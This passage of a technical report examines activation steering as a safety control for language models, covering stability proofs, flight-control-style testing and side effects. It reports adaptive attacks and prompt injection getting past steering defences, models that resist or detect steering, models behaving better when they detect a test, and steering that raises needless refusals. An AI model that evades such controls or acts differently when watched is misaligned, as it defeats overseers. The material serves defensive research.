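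Leith and Leithead also remark that engineers often cite slow-variation results to justify a design but rarely calculate the limit for their application. They suggest that this may be because the quantities are hard to evaluate. A reviewer who reads that a steering signal "varies slowly" should therefore ask for m, λ and the measured rate of change.

### One Lyapunov function for all regimes

A designer can avoid the limit on switching speed by finding a single Lyapunov function that falls in every regime. Changing regime then adds no energy, so the controller may switch at every token. For a loop with a single score, s² is such a function whenever every regime multiplies the error by a number between −1 and 1.

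If the function is a sum of squares and products of the scores, it also falls for every weighted average of the regimes' closed loops. It can therefore establish stability under interpolation as well as switching.

The method assumes an accurate linear model of each regime. It is conservative because it must allow for switching patterns that the real gate would never produce. For example, the warmth and caution corrections have no shared Lyapunov function, because alternating them at every token makes errors grow, but they are safe with a dwell time of five tokens. A compromise is to let the Lyapunov function change with the scheduling signal, which again requires a limit on how fast the signal changes.

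### Linear parameter-varying design

Linear parameter-varying (LPV) design accounts for the changing signal θ from the start. The engineer describes the plant by linear equations whose coefficients depend on θ, and a computer searches for a controller that also depends on θ. Bernhardsson and Åström summarise a 1995 version by Apkarian and Gahinet, which guarantees stability for every path of θ within a given range and limits how strongly disturbances can affect the error. The computer can check the conditions as a set of matrix inequalities.

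This version relies on the small-gain theorem, under which a loop is stable if the amplification around it is less than 1. Suppose θ never exceeds 0.5 in size and the rest of the loop amplifies signals by at most 1.8. The product is 0.9, so the loop is stable. If the rest of the loop amplified signals by 2.2, the product would be 1.1 and the test would fail, even if the signals always arrived with opposite signs and cancelled.

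LPV design assumes that the engineer has a model for every value of θ and can measure θ while the system runs. If θ depends on the plant's own state, some versions of the method can still be used by treating θ as free to vary within its range. Leith and Leithead point out that this approach covers every path the real system can take, but also many that it can't. The controller may then perform worse because it is designed to handle those impossible paths too.

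The main obstacle to proving stability for steering is the plant model. A designer would need equations for how the scores evolve in every context, and evidence that the measured signal determines which equations apply.

### The tracking bound for A-LQR

A-LQR, the linear-quadratic method, comes with a bound on tracking error across layers. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* starts with a reference path, the average activation at each layer for prompts with the wanted property. The distance from this path at a given layer is at most the sum of

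- the initial distance, multiplied by the amplification of the controlled layers in between;
- a contribution from each earlier layer, equal to mismatch + ½ × L × distance², also multiplied by the amplification that follows.

The mismatch arises because a layer doesn't turn one average activation exactly into the next. L measures the layer's curvature, that is, how quickly the linear approximation loses accuracy as the activation moves away from the reference path.

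Suppose the distance is a single number, each controlled layer halves it, the mismatch is 0.1 and L is 1. The bound then changes from layer to layer according to

next bound = 0.5 × bound + 0.1 + 0.5 × bound²

If the bound starts at 0, it settles at about 0.28. If it starts above 0.72, it grows without limit, so the guarantee holds only near the reference path. The bound also depends strongly on L. If the true L is 1.5, the bound reaches about 6 after 26 layers, the depth of Gemma 2 2B.

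The researchers estimate L by running the controlled model on random prompts, calculating the curvature each run implies, and taking the largest value at each layer. With these estimates, the bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B. However, the largest sampled value can't exceed the true maximum and may be well below it. The paper mentions a statistical method for choosing a safer, higher value.

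The theorem also assumes that the controller responds to every component of the deviation from the reference path, but A-LQR responds only to the projection on the steering vector. A designer would have to recalculate the amplification for the deployed rule before relying on the bound. Like PID Steering's stability result, the bound covers only one pass through the layers.

### CLABS: a stability condition across tokens

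CLABS, the controller by Eshraghi and colleagues, does have a stability analysis across tokens. It uses a fixed steering strength and controls how often to apply it. At each token, it calculates

error = setpoint − score

average error = (1 − β) × previous average + β × error

probability = p₀ + κₚ × error + κᵢ × average error

It limits the probability to between 0 and 1, then steers the token with that probability. The designer chooses the base probability p₀ so that the share of steered tokens meets a budget. κₚ and κᵢ are the proportional and integral gains, and β sets how quickly old errors fade.

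The analysis assumes that the score follows an equation like the one in the running example:

next score = φ × score + (1 − φ) × b + g × (1 if steered, 0 if not) + noise

With a = φ − g × κₚ, the average error settles if

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ g × κᵢ < (2 − β) × (1 + a) / β

The condition on a ensures that the proportional response never reverses the sign of an error. The other condition limits the integral gain. When both hold, random variation around the average also stays bounded, and the average error settles at

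[(1 − φ) × (setpoint − b) − g × p₀] / [1 − φ + g × (κₚ + κᵢ)]

Suppose the persistence φ is 0.8, the steering gain g is 1, the unsteered level b is −2, the setpoint is 0, p₀ is 0.2 and κₚ is 0.3. Without an integral term, the error settles at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. An integral gain of 0.5 cuts it to 0.2/1 = 0.2 and raises the share of steered tokens from 32% to 36%, short of the 40% needed to reach the setpoint exactly. With β = 0.2, the condition allows an integral gain of up to 13.5, so this design is well inside the certified region.

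These numbers describe the emotional role-play (context B) at a fixed strength of 10, because each unit of strength moves the next score by 0.1. The same strength has a different effect in the other contexts:

| Context | Steering gain g | a | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spreadsheet help | 2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| B: emotional role-play | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C: advice after a bereavement | 3 | −0.1 | No |

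Context C is outside the certified region because its steering gain is too high, but the full stability test shows that the average error would still settle in C. Eshraghi and colleagues' condition, which simplifies that test, is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

A more practical problem in context C is how far each steered token moves the score. If the score is 0, one steered token raises it to 2.7, which is 2.7 standard deviations above the target. The formula then gives a negative probability, so the controller stops steering until the score has fallen. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the formula's result always stays between 0 and 1. Lowering κₚ from 0.3 to 0.26 would bring context C back into the certified region but would barely change how far each token moves the score. A designer should therefore check how often the probability reaches 0 or 1,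 as well as whether the gains satisfy the condition.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested CLABS on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using it to reduce toxicity or induce fear or sadness. They also tested CFP, a simpler gate that has no memory and steers the tokens with the lowest scores. When only a small share of tokens could be steered, both methods changed the behaviour two to three times as much as steering randomly chosen tokens. When a moderate share could be steered, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the emotional shift produced by steering every token.

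They also compared answers to ordinary instructions while steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity. GPT-5 mini judged each answer against the unsteered model's answer:

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred to the unsteered answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% |
| Half, chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% |
| Half, chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% |

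Careful choice of tokens clearly helped, while memory made little difference at this budget. The results do not test the stability theorem. Eshraghi and colleagues recalibrated p₀ for each set of gains and note that the theory does not predict which gate will do best at a given budget.

The experiments used κₚ = 1, so the certificate holds only if g is no greater than φ. One steered token must therefore move the next score by less than one standard deviation. A designer has to measure both g and φ in every regime.

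### BarrierSteer

Barrier methods try to keep the activations inside a safe region instead of at a setpoint. A control barrier function B is positive inside the region and zero at its boundary. The controller has to satisfy

rate of change of B ≥ −α × B

If B is 2 and α is 0.1, B may fall by at most 0.2 per unit of time. At the boundary, where B is 0, it must not fall, and outside the region, where B is negative, it must rise.

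In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn these functions from data. Their method, BarrierSteer, trains small neural networks to distinguish the activations of safe answers from those of unsafe ones. Every token in an unsafe answer is treated as an unsafe example, because the labels don't mark where the harm begins. At each new token, a formula directly gives the smallest change to the activation that satisfies the barrier condition. This takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen 2 1.5B. The method can also combine several barriers into one.

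Tran and colleagues prove that an activation inside the learned region stays there, and that one outside returns to it, as long as a local approximation holds. They treat the change in activation from one token to the next as small and smooth. Consecutive tokens can be very different words, so the activation may change too much for this approximation to hold.

A one-dimensional example shows how the approximation can fail. Let B = h² − 1, so that values of h between −1 and 1 are unsafe. The activation moves from 1.1, which is safe, to −0.5, which is unsafe. At −0.5, B increases as h decreases, and the activation has just moved in that direction. The barrier condition is therefore satisfied, and the method makes no correction even though the activation is unsafe.

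The guaranteed return can also be slow. The main experiments use α = 0.01, which requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens.

The experimental results are much stronger than this guarantee. The table shows how often attacks produced harmful answers, before and after steering.

| | Nine standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% |
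| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

Tran and colleagues used the nine standard attacks to create the training data, although they tested on different harmful requests. The adaptive attack was new to the method and searched for prompts that got past the defence. It still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, with large differences between runs. This result is more relevant to a safety control because real attackers adapt too.

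General knowledge scores hardly changed for most models, but Qwen's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 25% to 13%. Raising α to 0.3 on Qwen cut the adaptive attack's success rate to about 1%, but the model then refused 70% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the learned barriers capture safety. They also state that it applies to the activations and is not a worst-case guarantee about the text.

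### A barrier with a safety margin

An ordinary barrier lets the model come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small error could push it across. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a margin. They define clearance as a toxicity threshold minus the current toxicity score, and use a barrier Lyapunov function that becomes infinite as the clearance falls to the margin:

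V = ln(clearance / (clearance − margin))

V grows without bound as the clearance approaches the margin. With a margin of 0.1, V is 0.41 at a clearance of 0.3, 2.4 at 0.11 and 4.6 at 0.101. The controller reduces V whenever the clearance is below a chosen target. Because V stays finite, the clearance can't reach the margin. Singh and colleagues prove that the clearance never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

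The proof applies to an idealised transformer in which depth is continuous and the controller acts at every instant, with no limit on the size of its push. The controller changes the first token's vector, which influences the last token through attention. The proof also requires that the toxicity classifier be smooth and that the push affect the classifier's score everywhere in the certified region.

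The guarantee does not apply to prompts whose initial clearance is at or below the margin, or is falling too fast, and the method has no procedure for handling them. This is a serious gap for a safety control, because a hostile prompt may start close to the boundary or beyond it.

Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach to the toxicity threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. No trial crossed the threshold, but 1.3% breached the margin, which the theorem rules out in continuous time. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simulation's discrete time steps caused the breaches. They leave a test on a pretrained model such as GPT-2 to future work.

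### What is a certificate worth?

These proofs describe how an error behaves in the long run, but a language model has a fixed number of layers. Over those layers, an unstable loop may amplify an error only slightly, while a stable loop can amplify it more before settling. A bound on the error at the last layer is therefore more useful for control across layers than a proof of stability. Stability matters more for control across the many tokens of a long reply.

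Bounded activations also don't guarantee harmless text. A controller can hold a score exactly at its setpoint while the model writes something dangerous that the score doesn't detect. For example, even perfect control of distance from the assistant could not distinguish Lu and colleagues' angel character from their demon.

The broadest objection is that a certificate covers only its model of the plant. The CLABS theorem is correct for a score that follows its linear equation, but it does not cover a conversation in which the language model's own words change b, or in which steering has the opposite effect.

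Defenders of these methods can reply that control engineers always prove things about models. An aircraft isn't linear either, and Leith and Leithead consider the usefulness of gain scheduling well established in practice. Designers can also use a proof to reject a bad design before running it and to identify the quantities they need to measure. For instance, the CLABS condition gives the highest certified proportional gain for a given steering gain.

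Margins can also compensate for some errors in the model. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute for the toxicity classifier never differs from it by more than 0.05, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute ensures a margin of at least 0.05 on the classifier.

The reply is a convincing defence of using proofs in design, but a much weaker defence of calling the resulting text safe. Aircraft engineers can test their models against physics and decades of flight data, while most of the constants in these steering proofs come from small samples or invented examples. A designer should use a certificate to reject unsuitable gains and to identify the assumptions to test.

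| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variation | Stability while the signal changes slowly enough | Stable at every fixed setting; known amplification, decay and rate of change | Stability under faster changes or strong hidden coupling |
| One Lyapunov function | Stability however fast the regimes switch | Accurate models of all regimes; one measure that falls in each | Safety of schedules that fail the test |
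| LPV design | Stability and limited error for any path of the signal within a range | A model for every signal value; signal measured live | That a language model fits the equations |
| A-LQR | A bound on distance from a reference path across layers | Smooth layers; reliable curvature constants; feedback on the full deviation | The bound for the deployed rule; behaviour across tokens |
| CLABS | The average error settles and its variation stays bounded | Linear scores; known persistence and steering gain; probability never at its limits | Stability when the limits apply or the context changes |
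| BarrierSteer | Activations stay in, or return to, a learned safe region | Accurate barriers; small, smooth movement between tokens | Safety of the text; large jumps between tokens |
| Barrier Lyapunov method | Clearance never falls to the margin | Continuous depth and control; smooth classifier; a suitable starting point | Results for real transformers and excluded prompts |

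## Testing the schedule and deciding whether to rely on it

A stability proof applies only to a mathematical model of the plant, so a designer also has to test the language model itself. Aircraft manufacturers run similar tests before a new flight control system flies, and much of their procedure suits a steering schedule.

### How engineers clear a flight controller

Engineers call this process clearance. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes how European industry does it. Before flight tests, engineers look for violations of the safety criteria at every point of the flight envelope, for every configuration of the aircraft and every combination of uncertain quantities. If they find one, they may change the controller or restrict where the aircraft can fly.

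To pass, the aircraft must be stable with some margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is an angle that describes how much extra delay the loop could tolerate. Engineers state gain margins in decibels (dB), where 6 dB is a factor of 2, 4 dB is about 1.6 and 2 dB is about 1.26.

The requirements can have two levels. For a small drone, *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) requires margins of 4 dB and 35° under expected conditions, but only 2 dB and 17.5° in the worst case. The margins achieved can also be much lower in the worst case. In *Overcoming Fundamental Control Limitations in Powered Descent Flight* (2026), the margins at the plant's input were well above the required 6 dB under expected conditions, but only about 2 dB in the worst case.

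In the running example, the schedule uses a gain of 6 in the spreadsheet conversation (context A) and 12 in the emotional role-play (context B). The product of g and the gain is 1.2 in both contexts, and the loop becomes unstable at 1.8. The gain margin is therefore 1.5, or 3.5 dB, which would fail the drone's 4 dB requirement.

Selier and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with linear analysis. Engineers then simulate the full nonlinear aircraft to check the problem areas and look for oscillations and controls that hit their limits. They must also show that the controller tolerates errors in the air-data signals that select its gains. Backup controllers add further cases to test.

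The number of cases grows quickly. Ten uncertain quantities, each at its lowest or highest value, give 1,024 combinations for every flight condition. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a European project with Airbus, current practice relies mainly on grids of test points and random sampling. Both can miss a rare combination that causes trouble.

Worst-case search looks for such combinations with an optimisation program that keeps changing the conditions to make the result as bad as possible. Industry specialists in Selier and colleagues' project rated it the most promising of five new methods because it works with almost any criterion. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite search for the worst pilot inputs and the worst errors in the aircraft model at the same time.

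Any violation that a worst-case search finds is real, but finding none doesn't prove that the controller is safe. CORDIS contrasts such searches with mathematical methods that can prove a whole region safe at once. A region may still be safe even if one of these methods fails to prove it.

Margins, tests with faulty signals, worst-case search and restrictions on use all carry over to steering, but covering an envelope does so badly. A flight envelope has a few measurable coordinates, such as speed and altitude, and engineers can bound the uncertain quantities. Conversations have no complete list of coordinates, so a designer can't cover them with a grid or know how much remains untested.

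### A test procedure in six stages

The designer should start with the stages in which a failure is easiest to diagnose.

| Stage | What to record | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design points | Score and strength at every token; quality of the text | A lasting miss, a strength that keeps jumping, or damaged text |
| 2. Points between them | The same, at several blends of the regimes | Results clearly worse than at both neighbouring design points |
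| 3. Conversations that cross a boundary | Number of switches, peak strength, time to settle | Flicker, a large jump, or errors that grow with each crossing |
| 4. Corrupted or delayed signals | Strength during the fault; time until the fallback starts | A strength outside the tested range, or no fallback |
| 5. Unfamiliar languages, topics and lengths | Range of signal readings, false alarms, missed harm | Confident readings far outside the calibration data, or slow drift |
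| 6. Inputs crafted to mislead the gate | Success rate and number of attempts | A harmful request that avoids steering, or a user who can set the strength |

At every stage, the designer should run the same conversations without steering and with the best fixed strength. A separate judge, either a person or another model, should rate the text. The alignment score can't be the only test of success, because the controller acts on it directly.

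At the design points, the designer can check the gain margin by multiplying every feedback gain by 1.6 and repeating the conversations. In the running example, this raises the gain in context A from 6 to 9.6 and errors grow by 12% per token, so the schedule fails. For a fixed strength, the same test shows how close the correction is to producing incoherent text.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a strong reason to test a schedule at points between those already tested. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated one. Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so ordinary vectors may behave better. But a designer who has tested strengths of 0 and 4 can't assume that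 a strength of 2 produces a milder version of the same behaviour.

Moving a conversation across the boundary between two regimes over many messages exposes bad blends, while crossing it in one message exposes stale integral terms. To test repeated crossings, the designer can alternate the two contexts for 20 messages and check whether the peak error rises. Each test should run in both directions, because the output of a controller with hysteresis or an integral term depends on earlier messages as well as the current one.

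**Corrupted or delayed signals.** The designer should add noise to the signal, freeze it, remove it and delay it. Even a short delay can matter. Suppose the steering code runs one token behind, so that the controller uses the previous score. With gains of 6 and 12, an error follows

next error = 0.8 × error − 1.2 × previous error

This produces swings that grow by about 10% per token, although the loop is stable without the delay. Lowering the gains to 4.5 and 9 makes the swings shrink by about 5% per token and raises the gain margin calculated without the delay to 6 dB. However, if the controller has no base strength or integral term, the lower gains make the offset in the role-play slightly larger, at −0.36 instead of −0.29.

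Testing at this stage should also cover false triggers. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. When a user interrupts, such a model can be slow to switch from speaking to listening and miss the first words. Chang and colleagues add a steering vector when a detector registers the interruption, then reduce its strength to zero over three time steps. On one model, PersonaPlex, this raised correct answers to interrupting questions from 28% to 45%.

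They then added the vector at random moments when no interruption had occurred. Answer quality, which GPT-4.1 mini rated from 1 to 5, fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent, probably because each trigger steered the model only briefly. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, however, a badly calibrated gate that steered whole replies cut accuracy on school maths to nearly zero. The designer therefore has to measure how much damage a false trigger does for each correction.

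The designer should test the schedule on languages and topics that played no part in the design, and on replies as long as the product allows. Calibration in English can fail in other languages, as Yoo and colleagues showed for the floor used in activation capping. An error that grows by 1% per token is only 22% larger after 20 tokens, which could be mistaken for noise, but it is more than seven times as large after 200 tokens.

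Testers should know how the schedule works and be free to adapt their attacks. They should craft inputs that keep the gate off, inputs that trigger it needlessly and inputs that hold it near a boundary. This is the counterpart of Menon and colleagues' joint search, because the worst input may be harmful only in a context that the schedule already handles poorly.

Replaying old attacks is a weak substitute for testing a defence with attacks adapted to it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a steering defence against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take over an AI agent. None of 2,052 replayed attacks from human testers succeeded, but a search for new ways to frame the instructions got past the defence on 3 of 18 development samples.

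### What the test results can prove

Suppose the schedule passes 300 independent boundary tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The failure rate could therefore still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million boundary crossings. When no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

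The tests must be independent and resemble real use. Thirty replies to each of ten prompts are not 300 independent tests. If the designer changes the schedule after a failure, they must restart the count with new conversations. The bound doesn't cover attackers who adapt. For Russinovich's replayed attacks, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the success rate, far below the rate at which the search for new framings succeeded.

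The accuracy of a gate can be misleading for a different reason. Suppose a gate catches 95% of harmful requests and misfires on 2% of the others, and that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful:

| | Requests | Gate fires |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 firings (about 4.5%) are correct. The correction will act on about 21 harmless requests for every harmful one, so its effect on harmless requests deserves at least as much testing as its effect on harmful ones. For half of the firings to be correct, the misfire rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

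A second check can reduce false alarms. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run cascades that begin with a probe of the activations that needs little compute. If a second classifier had the same error rates as the gate and made independent mistakes, about 69% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the system would catch only 90% of harmful requests. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

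Small differences in the gate's accuracy matter. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors from a model's own neurons without any training. These detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. If an untrained detector raised the misfire rate from 2% to 3%, only 3.1% of firings would be correct.

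### Side effects

**Lost capability.** According to the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, steering usually lowers scores on the multiple-choice MMLU exam by less than 5% but does more damage to the coherence of the text. In November 2026, after trying to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models, Harabor, Ye and colleagues similarly found in *Ghost Hunt* that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. These benchmarks can still reveal large losses, as they did for A-LQR, but the designer should also have the model write full answers.

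**Needless refusals.** A stronger correction can stop more attacks but also make the model refuse harmless requests, as happened when Tran and colleagues strengthened BarrierSteer. Tests should include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

Steering for a harmless purpose can make a model less safe. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors meant to make models more compliant cut Llama 3 8B's refusal rate from 86% to 30% and Gemma 7B's from 90% to 68%. Steering towards JSON output also lowered refusal rates, though by less. A designer should therefore repeat the product's existing safety tests even if the schedule controls only tone or format.

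*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tested 67 behaviours and found that a steering vector's cosine similarity to the refusal vector had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusals. Even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Designers therefore can't rely on low similarity to the refusal vector, as they sometimes do, to show that a new vector will leave refusals unchanged.

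Side effects between two traits can be asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this asymmetry.

The paper's own forecast uses only unsteered text. A matrix W, which the researchers fit to ordinary activations, predicts how a steering vector v will look a few layers later. A probe r measures how strongly the resulting activation expresses another behaviour:

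forecast side effect = (W v) · r

Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast needs at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, while the full measurement needs 128,000 steered ones. The forecast is accurate enough to suggest which behaviours to test first, but not to replace the tests.

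### Models that resist or notice steering

A model can sometimes recover from steering while the vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models practical questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again.

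The 70B model recovered in this way in 3.8% of steered replies, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained such a restart. Adding an instruction to get back on track after going off topic raised the 70B model's rate to 14.8%.

This resistance acts like a feedback loop that the designer didn't build, and it could weaken a useful correction. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't distinguish useful steering from harmful steering. But their vectors pushed the model away from the user's question. A correction that improves the answer is less likely to trigger a restart, so 3.8% is not a good estimate for a safety schedule. The designer should search steered replies for restarts and run all tests with the product's real system prompt.

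Noticing steering is a separate ability. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a concept vector had been added. The best detected 95.5% of new concepts with no false alarms, while the original models detected at most 8%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) presents evidence that models can detect earlier injections without such training.

Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, vectors that pushed towards wrong answers succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often on the fine-tuned models than on the originals. The fine-tuning may have made the models less robust. On Qwen 2.5 32B, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering.

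A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which removing a vector for evaluation awareness raised the misalignment score from 0% to 8%. Test conversations should therefore look like real ones. Subtracting such a vector during tests is another option, but this second correction may interfere with the schedule.

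### Comparison with other safeguards

| Safeguard | Cost | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | A few extra tokens; no access to the model's internals | Any behaviour that the designer can describe | The model ignores them or a user overrides them |
| Fine-tuning | Training data, computation and new tests of the whole model | Every context, without a scheduling signal | Unwanted changes in other behaviour |
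| Output filter | A check of every reply | Harm that is visible in the text | Missed harm, or harmless replies blocked |
| Scheduled steering | Little computation per token, but access to activations and tests of every regime and boundary | Behaviours for which a reliable vector exists | Wrong regime or strength, instability, side effects |

Written instructions are the first alternative to try, since they prevented cheating almost as well as the best steering vector in Meek and colleagues' tests. Gurgurov and colleagues found a larger advantage for steering when a reply had to meet two requirements, but only after training the gates jointly. Neither result justifies a schedule unless the remaining failures are serious enough to warrant the extra testing.

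CounterSteer provides the broadest comparison. It subtracts a vector from every token that a tool returns to the agent, such as the text of a web page. In a standard test on five models, it cut the share of attacks that compromised the agent from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The agents kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, although performance fell further on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text. On capable models, every defence that stopped more attacks than CounterSteer either lost 22–89% of that performance or required fine-tuning.

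Russinovich stresses that CounterSteer is always on, so an attacker has no detector to evade. In control terms, it still has a simple schedule, with one correction for text from tools and none for other text. The scheduling signal is the source of each token, which the software knows for certain and steering can't change. When a signal like this is available, it is a better choice than a classifier that estimates the context from activations.

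CounterSteer also shows that steering can protect against one kind of attack better than another. It largely stopped attackers from giving the agent new instructions, but it resisted only 13 of 18 attacks that changed a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment. Russinovich therefore recommends a separate control that tracks where each detail came from.

An output filter complements steering because it checks the finished text and can catch a harmful reply when the gate selects the wrong regime. A probe on steered activations is a less independent check, because steering may change the probe's output without making the text safer.

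### Steering in deployed products

At least one developer has documented steering as a safeguard in a commercial model. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, quoted in Willison (2026), lists steering vectors, prompt changes and light fine-tuning among the methods that limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, a classifier triggers these measures. A steering vector triggered this way amounts to a schedule with two regimes.

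The example shows that a developer considers the method practical, but it is weak evidence that scheduled steering prevents harm. The steering is meant to make the model less useful for one kind of work, which is easier than making a risky conversation go well. The quoted passage also gives no error rates for the classifier.

Anthropic designed the safeguard to be invisible to users. Forethought argues that this may conflict with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. The constitution commits Claude to being open about any way it is not helping fully. Invisible steering also removes a source of monitoring data, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

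### Acceptance criteria

The designer should set the criteria before testing, as Russinovich did by keeping a steering vector only if it passed tests fixed in advance. Two levels, like those for the drone, prevent good average results from hiding a bad regime. A set for the running example might look like this:

| Quantity | Typical conversations | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin | At least 1.6 (4 dB) | At least 1.26 (2 dB) |
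| Lasting miss in the alignment score | At most 0.25 | At most 1 |
| Harmful failures at boundaries | 95% upper bound of 1% | No severe failure left unexplained |
| Increase in needless refusals | At most 1 percentage point | At most 5 points in any language or topic |
| Loss of quality in written answers | At most 1 point out of 100 | At most 5 points on any task |
| Fall in refusals of other harmful requests | None that the tests can detect | At most 2 points |

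Only the first row comes from engineering practice. The other limits are examples, and a designer has to set them according to the harm each failure could cause. The schedule should also beat the simplest alternative, such as a written instruction or a fixed strength, by enough to justify the extra work it requires.

A failed criterion does not have to end the project. Selier and colleagues note that the limits on stability margins come from practical experience, so engineers may accept a small violation after further investigation. The clearance report records each violation and how the engineers dealt with it. The steering equivalent of a flight restriction is to use the schedule only for the languages, topics or reply lengths in which it passed, and the fallback elsewhere.

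### Monitoring and retesting

After release, the operator should track the following for each regime:

- how often the gate fires and how often it switches within a reply;
- how often the strength reaches its cap or the fallback takes over;
- how far the signal's readings have moved from those in the tests;
- how often the score looks good but a separate judge finds the text harmful or incoherent;
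- how often replies contain restarts or needless refusals.

The firing rate is useful mainly for detecting false alarms. With the gate in the earlier calculation, a rise in the misfire rate from 2% to 3% would increase firings by 48%, while doubling the number of harmful requests would increase them by only about 4%. To notice a wave of attacks, the operator has to review random samples of both the firings and the requests on which the gate stayed off.

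Some changes to the product require new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or any fine-tuning | All of them, after recomputing the vectors and thresholds |
| New system prompt | Design points, boundaries, resistance and crafted inputs |
| Compressed weights or new serving software | Design points, signal delays and fallback |
| New language, tool or longer replies | Unfamiliar inputs and boundaries, with new design points if needed |
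| Another steering vector | Design points, blends and side effects |
| New gate or threshold | Boundaries, faulty signals, false-alarm rates and crafted inputs |

A new model version needs the full set of tests because neither the gate nor the correction is likely to transfer unchanged. Lee and colleagues needed very different thresholds for different models. Fine-tuning can matter as much as a change of model, as the 4 to 25 point shift in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests shows. Even a new system prompt can have a large effect, since a single added instruction nearly quadrupled the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B recovered from steering.
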